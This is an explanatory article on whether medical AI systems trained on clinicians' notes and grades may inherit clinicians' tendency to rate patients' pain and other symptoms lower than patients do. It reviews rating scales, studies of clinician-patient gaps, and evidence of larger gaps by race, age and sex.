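# Will medical AI inherit clinicians' habit of underrating how bad patients feel?

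## What is being compared when doctors are said to underrate patients?

Clinicians tend to rate a patient's pain lower than the patient does. The same happens with many other symptoms, and the gap can be wider for some groups of patients. Medical AI systems learn largely from what clinicians write and decide, so they may pick up the same habit. To find out whether they do, we first need to know what people are comparing when they say that doctors underrate patients.

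In an invented example, a patient tells her doctor that her pain is 9 out of 10. The doctor, looking at her, would have said 6, and writes "moderate pain" in the note. Hospital staff describe similar moments. Lichtner, Dowding and Closs (2015), in *The relative meaning of absolute numbers*, studied how staff in four UK hospitals assess pain in patients with dementia. One senior charge nurse described patients who sit with a cup of tea and a biscuit and report a nine, while the nurse thinks "I wouldn't have scored you at nine". The nurse added that pain is individual, and that a score above four obliges staff to go back to the patient, so the reported nine still counted on that ward. In the invented example, whoever opens the chart the next day sees only "moderate pain" and cannot recover the patient's number.

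The patient's 9 is a self-report, meaning what a patient says about their own pain, symptoms or quality of life. The doctor's 6 is an observer rating, another person's estimate of how the patient feels. The observer can be a clinician, a relative or a trained coder who watches video. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "observer" more narrowly in *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), its guidance on measuring outcomes in trials, to mean someone like a parent or caregiver, and puts health professionals in a separate category. The difference matters little for the question of underrating, since both groups are judging how someone else feels.

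A patient-reported outcome (PRO) is a self-report collected with a standard questionnaire and recorded, in the FDA's wording, without "amendment or interpretation" by a clinician or anyone else. This makes it stricter than a remark in the consulting room. An assistant may read the questions aloud or mark the form for a patient who cannot hold a pen, provided the assistant interprets nothing. The FDA discourages relatives and nurses from answering as if they were the patient, and prefers that they report behaviour they can see. By that standard, the doctor's 6 is an odd measurement because it rates something the doctor cannot see.

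### The scales

Four scales recur in the research on this subject, and they do not all run in the same direction.

| Scale | Who gives the rating | Range | Worst end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 pain score | Usually the patient | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| CTCAE (side effects in cancer trials) | Clinician | Grades 1 to 5 | 5 |
| PRO-CTCAE (its patient version) | Patient | 0 to 4 per question | 4 |
| KOOS (knee problems) | Patient | 0 to 100 per subscale | 0 |

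On the 0–10 score, 0 means no pain and 10 the worst pain imaginable. Clinicians often convert the number into a word, but they disagree about the cutoffs. *Influence of the Cognitive and Emotional Status of Patients with Chronic Pain* classifies 1–3 as mild, 4–6 as moderate and 7–10 as severe. A scheme for cancer patients in *Cancer Pain Assessment and Classification* also counts 4 as mild. Under either scheme a 6 is moderate and a 9 is severe, so a doctor who guesses 6 when the patient would say 9 will write "moderate" for pain the patient rates as severe.

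Clinicians in cancer trials grade side effects with the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. Lymph node pain, which can only be graded up to 3, is grade 2 if it is moderate or limits activities like cooking and shopping, and grade 3 if it is severe or limits washing and dressing. The general guideline for the grades also refers to treatment, which a patient at grade 1 does not need. A CTCAE grade therefore combines how bad the patient feels, what she can still do and what treatment the clinician thinks she needs.

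In the patient version, she answers the questions herself. For general pain, the National Cancer Institute's *NCI-PRO-CTCAE® Items-English (Universal)* (2023) has three: how often she had pain in the last seven days, how severe it was at its worst, and how much it interfered with her usual activities. The library has 124 questions on 78 symptoms. The institute has no standard rule for combining the answers about a symptom into one score, and it wants researchers to present the answers alongside clinicians' grades, as a complement.

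Clinicians' and patients' ratings are hard to compare because they can cover different periods. Atkinson, Ryan and colleagues (2016) point out that a clinician's grade on the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) covers the whole time since the last visit, often two to four weeks, while the patient version covers the past seven days. If a patient's worst day was three weeks ago, she and her clinician can give different answers and both be right.

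KOOS, the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score, has 42 questions in five separately scored groups. Nine concern pain. *Symptomatic knee disorders in floor layers and graphic designers* lists these nine, one on how often the knee hurts and eight on how much it hurts in particular situations, such as on the stairs or in bed at night. The trial protocol *Treatment of osteoarthritis with autologous, micro-fragmented adipose tissue* describes the scoring. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points for severity, and researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 (extreme problems) to 100 (no problems). A patient who answers 2 throughout scores 50. A lower KOOS score is worse, the reverse of the 0–10 score.

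### Why nobody can check the nine

No instrument measures pain the way a thermometer measures fever, partly because of what pain is. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with tissue damage, or that resembles an experience that does. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain how the association arrived at this wording. Pain can occur without visible damage, and nobody can infer it from the activity of sensory nerves alone, so a normal scan or a lack of nerve activity doesn't show that the patient is wrong. During the drafting, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues urged the association to separate the question of what it is to be in pain from the question of how to tell whether someone is. A doctor who underrates a patient's pain gets the second question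 wrong.

Evidence of pain can come only from the body or from behaviour, the two categories into which Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, divide its signs. They class speech as behaviour, along with grimacing and pulling away. Bodily signs such as sweating and heart rhythm are poor gauges of pain because they follow arousal, which fear can also cause. Brain imaging has done better, and researchers have used it to predict the intensity of pain they induced in the laboratory, but it is expensive and technically demanding. As of October 2026, Larsson and Eriksson (2026), in *Beyond Pain Scores*, found no single biological marker of pain in routine clinical use. Better machines will not easily remove the circularity in validating a pain meter, which requires knowing how much pain the test subjects were in, usually by asking them.

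That is why self-report serves as the standard. Djordjevic and Saab (2024), in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, trace its status to Henry Beecher, who made patients' own scores a measurement in research, and to Margo McCaffery, who told clinicians that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". Djordjevic and Saab think this goes too far if it means that a patient can never be mistaken, since a psychiatrist can correct a patient who sincerely believes she is depressed. They still want self-report as the ground truth, with bodily measures added.

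That seems about the right weight to give the patient's report. In its 2019 draft, the pain association wrote that a person's report of pain should be "accepted as such and respected", but it kept only "respected" in the final text. The FDA describes many patient-reported outcomes as direct measures and adds that "direct" does not mean free of error. The patient feels the pain, while the doctor has to infer it from clues, including what the patient says. Unless there is a particular reason to doubt the patient, her 9 is better evidence than the doctor's 6.

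### What a gap can and cannot prove

Even so, the three points between 9 and 6 do not all have to be the doctor's mistake. People use the numbers differently. Wiederien, Wang and Frey-Law (2024), in *Assessing how individuals conceptualize numeric pain ratings*, worked with a questionnaire that asks what number a person would give to a mild, a moderate and a severe headache, joint injury and so on. In earlier research with it, one cluster of people placed mild-to-severe pain between about 1.5 and 5.5 and another between about 2.5 and 7.5. These personal yardsticks are fairly stable: when people with chronic pain answered again a week later, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.70 to 0.76. A doctor from the low-scoring cluster and a patient from the high-scoring one could agree that a pain is severe and still name numbers two points apart. (The doctor who wrote "moderate" cannot use that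 excuse, unless the word came from a chart that converts numbers automatically.)

Experience probably also changes how people use the pain scale. A consultant in the study by Lichtner and colleagues remarked that someone who has only ever cut a finger has no reference point for a burst appendix. Doctors have seen burst appendixes, and may as a group reserve the 10 for pain that severe. *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients* reports that when patients imagined painful events and scored them, a single score gave no reliable information about an event's intensity, except at the extremes. Averaging over many people cancels out individual differences in how they use the scale, but not a difference that all doctors share. An average gap across thousands of patients is therefore far better evidence of underrating than a single 9 and a single 6, but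 it could still arise because doctors use the scale differently.

Patients also adjust their answers depending on who is asking. In interviews for *Communicating and understanding pain*, people with sickle cell disorder, an inherited blood disease that causes bouts of severe pain, said they expected staff to be sceptical and to scrutinise their behaviour. A patient who expects this may give a higher pain rating to be taken seriously, while a stoical patient may give a lower one. The same person's ratings can also be inconsistent. In an experiment by Prkachin and Hammal's group, participants who had marked the pain of ice-cold water as the worst imaginable often chose a much milder description on a second scale.

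So "underestimation" is best taken to mean only that an observer's rating, or a model's output, is milder than the same patient's self-report. Deciding whether the observer made a mistake requires further evidence.

Infants cannot report their own pain, and people with severe dementia often cannot, so sometimes there is no self-report to compare with a clinician's rating. On the wards that Lichtner and colleagues visited, staff studied such patients' body language and entered a score on their behalf. Anyone who later assumes that the pain scores in such a chart are self-reports will mistake some observer ratings for the patient's own.

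### Underrating everyone, and underrating some more than others

Suppose doctors rate every patient's pain two points lower than the patient does. They underestimate everyone's pain equally. Now suppose they rate it one point lower for men and three points lower for women who report the same pain. The average gap may still be two points, but the underestimation is now *unequal* because the gap is larger for one group than for another with the same self-report.

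General and unequal underestimation require different evidence. To show general underestimation, a researcher needs patients and clinicians to rate the same pain. To show that clinicians underrate one group more than another, the researcher needs these paired ratings for both groups and has to compare patients who reported the same level of pain. Finding that one group receives fewer painkillers is not enough, because the groups may have reported different levels of pain or had different conditions. An audit of an AI system that only compares its ratings for men and women will also miss general underestimation, such as a model rating everyone's pain two points too low.

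### What a model learns from

A label is the answer developers want a model to reproduce for a given example. To train a model to read knee X-rays, they give it an image and it produces a guess. A program measures how far the guess is from the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next guess is a little closer. After many thousands of rounds, the guesses resemble the labels, but no step in this procedure checks whether the labels were right.

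Developers could label the case of the patient who said 9 with her 9, the doctor's 6, the word "moderate" or the drug the doctor prescribed. The drug would be a proxy label, which stands in for what they want to know, in this case the pain she felt. If they choose the 6, a model that learns its task perfectly will output 6, and it will get full marks when they test it against other doctors' 6s.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write text, including clinical notes. For most of its training, the label is the next piece of text, so nobody has to decide how much pain any patient was in. If doctors tend to write "moderate pain" after a certain kind of story in their notes, the model learns to do the same. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, which may weaken or strengthen this habit.

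Clinical AI tools receive different information about symptoms depending on where they are used. Triage software ranks patients by urgency, often from a complaint and a pain score that a nurse has entered. Note-writing tools draft the record from the consultation itself, so they can either keep a patient's pain score of 9 or turn it into "moderate". If the note says only "moderate", a tool that later summarises it has no access to the score. Image-reading tools don't receive the patient's account unless developers used it as the training label. Pain monitors track the face or body, mainly for people who cannot speak for themselves, and developers commonly train them on human coders' ratings. In patient chat, patients type their scores themselves, without a clinician in between.

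## How far do clinicians underrate pain and other symptoms?

Between 1990 and 2016, researchers published at least 80 studies in which patients in hospitals and similar institutions rated their pain and a health professional rated the same pain within 24 hours. The studies covered 20,496 patients. A review of all 80 counted a difference between the two ratings only if it was at least a tenth of the scale (one point on a 0–10 scale). By that rule, professionals underestimated pain in 62 studies (78%) and overestimated it in one. The other 17 found no difference that large.

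Eleven of the studies had more than 200 patients, recruited them comprehensively or at random, and kept patients and clinicians blind to each other's ratings. Ten of those eleven found underestimation, so poor study design does not explain it. The gap also tended to grow as pain got worse, though part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, since a second rating tends to be less extreme than an extreme first one.

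In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, 36 nurses rated the pain of 100 patients about 1.5 points lower out of 10 than the patients did (6.77 against 8.24 on average). The gap was about the same at triage (7.60 against 9.13) as in the clinical area (5.94 against 7.36). But the correlation between nurses' and patients' scores was 0.61 at triage and only 0.37 in the clinical area, so nurses in the clinical area were worse at telling which patients were in the most pain.

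Doctors' ratings were closer to patients' in *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, averaging 6.3 against the patients' 7.0. A gap of 0.7 would count as no difference in the review of 80 studies. But doctors rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70% of the 77 pairs, and higher in 17%. The overestimates offset some of the underestimates, so the average makes underrating look rarer than it was. Patients rated their pain 8 or more in 48% of cases, and doctors did so in 26%.

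### Other symptoms in cancer care

Much of the evidence on other symptoms comes from cancer care, where clinicians in trials must grade side effects and patients often fill in a questionnaire too. In one European comparison, 1,933 patients taking strong opioids for cancer pain rated eleven symptoms, and a nurse or doctor rated the same symptoms on the same day. Both used four-step scales, which ran from "none" to "severe" for the professionals and from "not at all" to "very much" for the patients. The first two columns of figures give the share of patients in the top two steps, which the researchers treated as moderate or severe.

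| Symptom | According to patients | According to professionals | Professional at least two steps lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite loss | 47% | 25% | 19.4% |
| Pain | 67% | 47% | 9.2% |
| General weakness | 65% | 47% | 10.6% |
| Fatigue | 71% | 54% | 13.4% |
| Constipation | 45% | 30% | 11.6% |
| Depression | 31% | 17% | 10.4% |
| Breathlessness | 30% | 16% | 10.1% |
| Nausea | 27% | 14% | 10.3% |
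| Poor sleep | 32% | 21% | 10.2% |
| Vomiting | 14% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Diarrhoea | 14% | 6% | 7.3% |

The professionals' figure is lower for every symptom, but the two ratings matched or differed by one step in 79% to 93% of pairs, depending on the symptom. The researchers called a one-step difference good agreement, which is generous on a four-step scale, where one step separates mild from moderate pain. Their published averages imply that professionals rated pain lower than the patient did in about 42% of pairs, the same in 47% and higher in 11%.

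Some of this gap may come from differences in the questions. Patients were describing the past week and professionals the past 24 hours, and a patient's "quite a bit" need not mean the same as a nurse's "moderate". But the results varied by country even though the questions were much the same everywhere. Professionals were at least two steps too low in 3% of ratings in Italy and in more than 22% in Germany and Switzerland. The hospitals had volunteered, so the differences may be between particular wards rather than countries. Either way, there doesn't seem to be a fixed amount that could be added to every clinician's rating to correct it.

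Clinicians also miss symptoms entirely. Arenare, Di Liello and colleagues (2024), in *Under-reporting of subjective symptoms and its prognostic value*, pooled 12 randomised trials run by the National Cancer Institute in Naples. They compared physicians' grades for six side effects with questionnaires from 2,603 patients with advanced cancer. They counted a symptom as under-reported when the patient reported at least a little of it and the physician graded it 0, meaning absent. The rate of under-reporting ranged from 52.7% for nausea to 80.5% for appetite loss, with vomiting, constipation, diarrhoea and fatigue in between.

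That is a low bar for under-reporting. A patient with "a little" appetite loss counts, even if the cancer had spoiled her appetite before treatment began and the physician was recording only what the drugs had done. Severe symptoms are a fairer test. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an earlier analysis of three trials in breast and lung cancer, in which physicians under-reported 41–74% of symptoms of any severity and 13–50% of severe ones. So physicians overlook fewer severe symptoms than mild ones, but for some symptoms they still miss half. (This is compatible with a pain gap that grows with severity. Severe pain is harder to overlook, but there is also more room to mark it down.)

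Physicians also under-report symptoms in patients on newer treatments such as PARP inhibitors, cancer drugs that block a protein tumour cells use to repair their DNA. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* found that, among women taking these drugs for ovarian cancer, physicians under-reported joint pain in 70.2% of cases and fatigue in 67.5%. They often did so even when the patient called the symptom moderate, severe or very severe.

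Atkinson and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared clinicians' CTCAE grades with patients' own ratings. Many of these measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For pain, kappa was 0.16 in one study and 0.29 in another. Across all symptoms, 21 of the 28 studies found only poor to moderate agreement, and three found strong agreement. Kappa doesn't measure which side gave the milder rating, but several of the studies report this. In one, 30% of colorectal cancer patients reported severe nerve damage from chemotherapy, while clinicians identified it in 10%. In another, which covered nine symptoms in 422 people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, patients gave the higher severity rating more often than clinicians did for every symptom.

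Research in primary care, however, has found that general practitioners and nurses overestimate symptoms. Some earlier studies of seriously ill patients also found that professionals overrate anxiety and depression while underrating physical complaints. The European comparison found no such split, and its professionals underrated depression about as much as breathlessness.

Underrating also does not necessarily make new drugs look easier to tolerate than they are. *Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* compares patients' reports with clinicians' side-effect reports in 207 randomised trials. Patients' reports were more favourable to the new treatment than clinicians' reports in half of the trials, and less favourable in 14%. Outright contradictions, with one source favouring the new treatment and the other the old, were less common, occurring in 35 trials. The two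 kinds of report were also judged by different criteria. Clinicians' reports counted against a treatment if at least two side effects were each five percentage points more common with it, while patients' questionnaires generally had to show a statistically significant difference. Still, such a lopsided result would be unexpected if clinicians missed the same share of symptoms in both groups. Perhaps they look harder for side effects when a drug is new.

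### Why the ratings differ

The simplest explanation is that clinicians often don't ask. *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Symptom Monitoring During Outpatient Chemotherapy* reports interviews with patients and staff at clinics where it was often up to the patient to raise a symptom. Both groups agreed that patients left many symptoms unmentioned or made them sound milder than they were. Staff thought patients feared losing part of their treatment if they complained, though none of the patients interviewed said so. Both groups thought some patients believed they should "tough it out". Patients can also under-report out of deference. A participant in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* had under-reported pain because the doctor "knows more than I do about what is wrong with me". Clinicians who hear an understated account will rate the symptom too low, and a symptom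 nobody mentions may never be recorded.

A large trial has since tested what happens when clinicians see patients' own reports of their symptoms. Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*, had 1,013 cancer patients in ten countries fill in a questionnaire covering 17 symptoms. Two clinicians then independently graded each patient's symptoms. For a random half of the patients, the clinicians could see the questionnaire results as they graded. When they could see the results, the two clinicians agreed more closely on 13 of the 17 symptoms, and they found more symptoms. They agreed that insomnia was absent or too slight to grade in 28% of patients, compared with 38% when they couldn't see the results. For memory problems, the figures were 46% and 55%.

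The figures for pain barely changed, at 24% with the answers and 25% without, and agreement between the clinicians stayed the same. Lack of information therefore seems to be a good explanation for missed insomnia but a poor one for underrated pain, which clinicians already ask about routinely. The clinicians may also have had less to correct for pain. The trial can't rule this out because it did not set out to measure how far their grades fell below the patients' own ratings.

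When the two clinicians graded pain without the questionnaires, their grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.80 (another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect). That figure is for the average of two ratings, and it works out to about 0.67 for a single rating. In the European comparison, the corresponding figure for a professional and a patient was 0.46. The comparison is rough because the patients and scales were different, but it suggests that clinicians agree with each other about pain more than they agree with the patient.

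A second explanation is that clinicians go by what they can see. In the European comparison, they did best on vomiting and worst on appetite loss. A study of 66 people with lung cancer, included in the review by Atkinson and colleagues, found a kappa of 0.71 for coughing up blood and 0.03 for insomnia. Among bowel complaints, agreement is much better on diarrhoea than on inflammation of the rectum. But clinicians also have to look for a visible symptom and think it worth recording. A rash is about as visible as a side effect can be, yet physicians under-reported it in 57% of cases among the women on PARP inhibitors.

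Clinicians may also underrate pain more as they gain experience. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, a brain-imaging study, describes a popular theory that daily exposure to severe suffering changes clinicians' idea of what extreme pain is. The research it cites finds underestimation already in university students and more of it after long experience, and suggests that women and ethnic minorities are affected most. Solomon's 2001 review, *Congruence between health professionals’ and patients’ pain ratings*, also concluded that underestimation grows with clinical experience. Doctors may give lower ratings without becoming callous, since a doctor who reserves the top pain score for something like a burst appendix can still sympathize with a patient who has a sprained ankle.

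Suspicion may be another cause. The charge nurse who wouldn't have scored the tea-drinking patient at nine is an example, and the same imaging study found that both distrust and medical training altered the response of brain regions involved in processing other people's pain. But a change in brain activity doesn't show that distrust causes a two-point gap on a ward. The European comparison offers a weak test. If suspicion were the main cause, we would expect professionals to underrate patients with a history of drug abuse more often than others, because staff might suspect them of wanting opioids. Professionals underrated these patients slightly less often (9.2% of ratings against 10.8%) and overrated them more often. But there were only about 19 such patients, all with cancer, which may be the diagnosis least likely to arouse suspicion.

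The last explanation is that patients and clinicians use the numbers differently. In *postoperative pain assessment based on numeric ratings*, 10,434 patients scored their pain from 0 to 10 the day after surgery and also described it in words. The researchers wanted to know which scores patients and professionals regarded as bearable, and found that the two groups interpreted the scores differently. This could account for a good part of a one-point gap in pain scores. It explains the Naples trials much less well, because the physicians' grade there was 0, which means that the symptom is absent.

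In cancer trials, a symptom grade of 2 or more can also mean a lower dose or exclusion from the trial. One Japanese trial of a colorectal cancer drug admitted only patients whose symptoms were at grade 0 or 1, and physicians recorded nobody with significant symptoms at the start. Yet *Patient‐reported symptom burden as a prognostic factor in treatment with first‐line cetuximab* reports that 55 of the 137 patients (40%) said on the questionnaire that they had at least one of eight symptoms "quite a bit" or "very much". A doctor who thinks a patient would benefit from a trial has little reason to look for symptoms that would exclude them, though nothing shows that these physicians lowered their grades to get patients in.

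These explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. Missing information probably matters most for symptoms that clinicians rarely ask about. For pain, it seems more likely that clinicians hear the patient's account and then rate the pain as less severe than the patient does.

### What clinicians' grades predict

A clinician who rates a symptom as milder than the patient does might be adding information that the patient's rating lacks. The best evidence for this comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where 163 people starting chemotherapy for lung cancer answered questions adapted from the CTCAE on a tablet before each visit. Their nurses and oncologists graded the same symptoms in the chart. The patients took part for 12 months on average, and 67 died during the study.

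The researchers then compared how well clinicians' and patients' ratings predicted death, using hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that patients who have reached a given severity die at twice the rate of those who haven't. The hazard ratio for fatigue rated moderate or worse was 2.75 when clinicians did the rating and 1.46 when patients did, and the patients' result could have been due to chance. The difference was greatest for a general score of physical capability. Patients whom clinicians judged unable to work or carry on normal activity had a hazard ratio of 6.39, compared with 1.40 for patients who judged themselves that way. Clinicians' ratings of fatigue, pain and capability also predicted emergency visits better than patients' ratings did, and adding the patients' ratings did not improve the predictions.

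Patients' ratings tracked daily health more closely than clinicians' ratings did, as measured by a standard questionnaire on mobility, self-care, pain, mood and usual activities. This is weaker evidence for the accuracy of patients' ratings because patients also filled in the questionnaire, and one person's answers on two measures tend to match.

At some point, 37% of patients reported severe fatigue, but clinicians reported it for only 17%. Of the patients clinicians rated as severely fatigued, 57% died, compared with 48% of those who rated themselves that way. Clinicians seem to have reserved "severe" for people who were seriously ill. They presumably knew the scan and blood results, and some of that knowledge seems to have influenced a grade that was supposed to measure tiredness. Severe pain, however, predicted death about equally well whether the patient (2.18) or the clinician (2.29)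 reported it, so for the symptom people argue about most, clinicians' ratings lose their predictive advantage at the top of the scale.

This evidence comes from one hospital and 20 clinicians, and larger studies give more support to patients' reports. An analysis of 2,279 patients in 14 trials, summarised by the EORTC (2012), a European cancer research organisation, compared physicians' and patients' ratings from the day each patient entered a trial. The two sets of ratings together predicted survival better than the physicians' ratings alone. Arenare and colleagues found that patients who reported appetite loss, vomiting or fatigue died sooner, after allowing for age, sex and general fitness.

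The largest collection of evidence so far is a 2025 review by Ryan Huang and colleagues of 69 randomised trials with 44,030 patients, summarised in Oncology News' *Patient-reported outcomes provide independent prognostic information in cancer*. Worse self-reported pain, fatigue, breathlessness, appetite and nausea at the start of a trial were each associated with shorter survival after adjustment for clinical factors. Insomnia, constipation and diarrhoea were not. The effects were modest (the hazard ratio for pain was 1.07), and Huang and colleagues tested whether self-reports predict survival, not whether they predict it better than clinicians' grades for the same symptoms. The review therefore doesn't overturn the New York result, but it is good evidence that patients' reports carry some information about who will live longer.

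It is unclear whether disagreement between patients and clinicians is itself a warning sign. In the Japanese colorectal cancer trial, *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events* linked such disagreement to a poor prognosis. Arenare and colleagues found no association between under-reporting and survival in a pool of patients about twenty times larger, so their result is safer to rely on.

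Survival is an odd way to decide who is right about a symptom. A migraine can be agonising without threatening life, and a doctor who rated it 3 because the patient was in no danger would be right about the danger but would underrate the pain. Developers who want a model to warn of emergencies have good reason to train it on clinicians' grades. For a model meant to estimate how much pain someone is in, the New York study gives them no reason to prefer the clinician's rating to the patient's.

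## Whose pain is underrated most?

*Identifying Patients Whose Symptoms Are Underrecognized During Treatment With Breast Radiotherapy* (2022) is the study that comes closest to showing whether clinicians underrate some groups more than others. It compares questionnaires from women having radiotherapy for breast cancer at 29 practices in Michigan between 2012 and 2020 with physicians' CTCAE grades. Of 13,725 patients, 9,941 filled in at least one questionnaire during treatment, and physicians graded the same symptoms within three days for 9,868 of them. About 17% of the women were Black and 80% were white.

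The researchers ignored small disagreements. They measured how often physicians recorded nothing when patients reported a substantial symptom, or at most a mild problem when patients reported severe pain. *Identifying Patients Whose Symptoms Are Under-Recognized During Breast Radiotherapy* (Jagsi, Griffith, Vicini and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract on the same patients, gives the exact cutoffs.

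| Symptom | Patient's report | Physician's grade | Share of such reports underrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 4–6 out of 10, or 7–10 | 0 for a report of 4–6; 0 or 1 for 7–10 | 30.9% |
| Itching | Bothered often or all the time | 0 | 36.7% |
| Swelling | Bothered often or all the time | 0 | 51.4% |
| Fatigue | Significant fatigue most of the time or always | 0 | 18.8% |

This is a strict test for pain, since a pair did not count if the patient reported a 6 and her physician graded the pain as mild. Physicians must therefore have given the milder rating more than 30.9% of the time. They also missed swelling far more often than fatigue, even though they can see and feel a swollen breast, which doesn't fit well with the idea that clinicians do best on visible symptoms. Perhaps the physicians thought some swelling was normal after surgery and not worth a grade.

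Physicians missed a substantial symptom at least once in 53.2% of the 5,510 patients who reported one. The odds of this were 1.56 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.88). If physicians missed a symptom in 50% of white patients, for example, that ratio would mean they missed one in about 61% of Black patients. The ratio was 1.52 for a small group that included Asian, Arab and American Indian patients. Compared with patients in their sixties, the odds were 1.35 times as high for women under 50 and 1.19 times as high for women in their fifties. The odds were also 1.54 times as high for patients with a male physician as for those with a female physician, a difference about as large as that between Black and white patients.

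The racial gap was larger in the first analysis of these data. *Under-recognition of Symptoms May Be Common in Patients With Breast Cancer*, the American Association for Cancer Research's report on the 2020 conference presentation, gives 92% higher odds for Black patients, compared with 56% in the final paper. The final paper used a multilevel model, which can account for patients sharing a physician or a practice. If that is what shrank the gap, some of the original gap arose because Black patients more often went to physicians who miss more symptoms in everyone. That would still be bad for Black patients, but it would not mean that a given physician treats them differently from other patients.

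The study compares patients with roughly similar self-reports, because it applies the same cutoffs to everyone and includes only those who reported a substantial symptom. But a 7 and a 10 both count as severe pain, and a woman who reported bad symptoms at five visits gave her physician more chances to miss one than a woman who reported them once. Even so, the study is much better evidence of unequal underestimation than most research on race, sex and pain, which lacks either the patient's own score or the clinician's rating.

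### Black patients and white patients

Reshma Jagsi, who presented the Michigan results, suggested that medical professionals may have mistaken ideas about how much pain patients of different ages and races can tolerate. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues had already tested a version of this explanation in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016). They asked 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to rate 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true". Eleven of the statements were false, such as that Black people's skin is thicker or that their blood clots more quickly.

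About half of the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. "Possibly" is a weak form of belief, and even counting it, the average trainee accepted only about 12% of the false statements. But around 40% of first- and second-year students accepted that Black people's skin is thicker, as did 25% of residents. Far fewer accepted the belief most obviously relevant to pain, that Black people have less sensitive nerve endings (14% of second-year students, 4% of residents).

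Each trainee also read two invented cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, as shown by a name and a stated race, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. The trainees estimated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. Those who held more false beliefs than average, by one standard deviation, rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, while those one standard deviation below average rated it about half a point higher. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the experiment does not show that white trainees as a group rated Black patients' pain lower.

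Trainees with more false beliefs rated the white patient's pain higher than other trainees did, but rated the Black patient's pain about the same. Hoffman and colleagues think this may reflect extra sympathy for patients of one's own race. The trainees who rated the Black patient's pain higher than the white patient's may have known that Black patients tend to report more pain, or they may have been trying to compensate for a disparity they had heard about.

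The researchers also asked the trainees which painkiller each patient should get. Most of a panel of ten experienced physicians would have prescribed an opioid or similar drug in both cases, so the researchers counted that as the accurate answer. Trainees with more false beliefs were 15 percentage points less likely to choose it for the Black patient than for the white one. Trainees with fewer false beliefs did not differ significantly in their choices for the two patients. Across the sample, trainees who rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's also tended to recommend less suitable treatment for the Black patient (correlation 0.46). This is evidence that rating and treatment are connected, but the researchers measured beliefs rather than changing them, so something else about these trainees could explain both.

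The design isolates the effect of race well because nothing else changes systematically between the two invented patients. But neither patient gave a pain score, so the study cannot show whether the trainees underestimated pain, equally or unequally. The same limit applies to *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, in which Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain. They traced the assumption more to beliefs about social status and the hardship that comes with low status than to race itself. If they are right, clinicians may make the same mistake about poor white patients.

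Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by Staton and colleagues in which real patients and their physicians rated the same pain. The physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. But these percentages don't compare patients who reported the same amount of pain. If Black patients reported more pain, and clinicians underestimate pain more as it gets worse, some of the difference would appear even if physicians responded to a rating of 8 the same way regardless of the patient's race.

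There is much more research on who receives painkillers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of twenty years of American studies, which found that racial and ethnic minority patients received less pain treatment than non-Hispanic white patients across settings and types of pain. The paper also reports that emergency departments prescribed more opioids after campaigns for better pain care in the late 1990s, but white patients remained more likely than others to receive them.

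Some of these studies compare groups that reported similar pain. In one that Hoffman and colleagues describe, emergency staff gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients with broken arms or legs. But the study measured treatment, not how much pain staff thought the patients were in. A doctor who gives nothing to a patient reporting an 8 may be underrating the pain, privately thinking it is a 4, or may believe the 8 and withhold the drug for another reason, such as doubting that the patient will take it as directed.

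Unequal treatment can also take forms other than fewer opioids. *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany* cites a Johns Hopkins University study, presented in 2024, in which Black patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive opioids *alone* after surgery. White patients more often got a combination of painkillers, which tends to control pain better and carries less risk of dependence. Someone who counted only opioid prescriptions would have missed this difference, or even concluded that Black patients were getting better care.

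### Women and men

The Michigan study included only women, so it cannot show whether physicians miss women's symptoms more than men's. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the emergency study of 77 patients and their doctors, the doctors disproportionately underestimated women's pain. This is only a hint, because 77 patients are too few to compare men and women who reported the same score.

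Research on children suggests that adults may misjudge pain in both directions rather than consistently underrate it. *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture* compared 160 adults' estimates of children's pain during blood draws with the children's own ratings. The adults were right about boys 35% of the time and about girls 26% of the time. They both underestimated and overestimated girls' pain more often than boys', and the difference was larger for overestimates. Adults might therefore find girls harder to read, even though the underestimates alone would suggest that they dismiss girls' pain.

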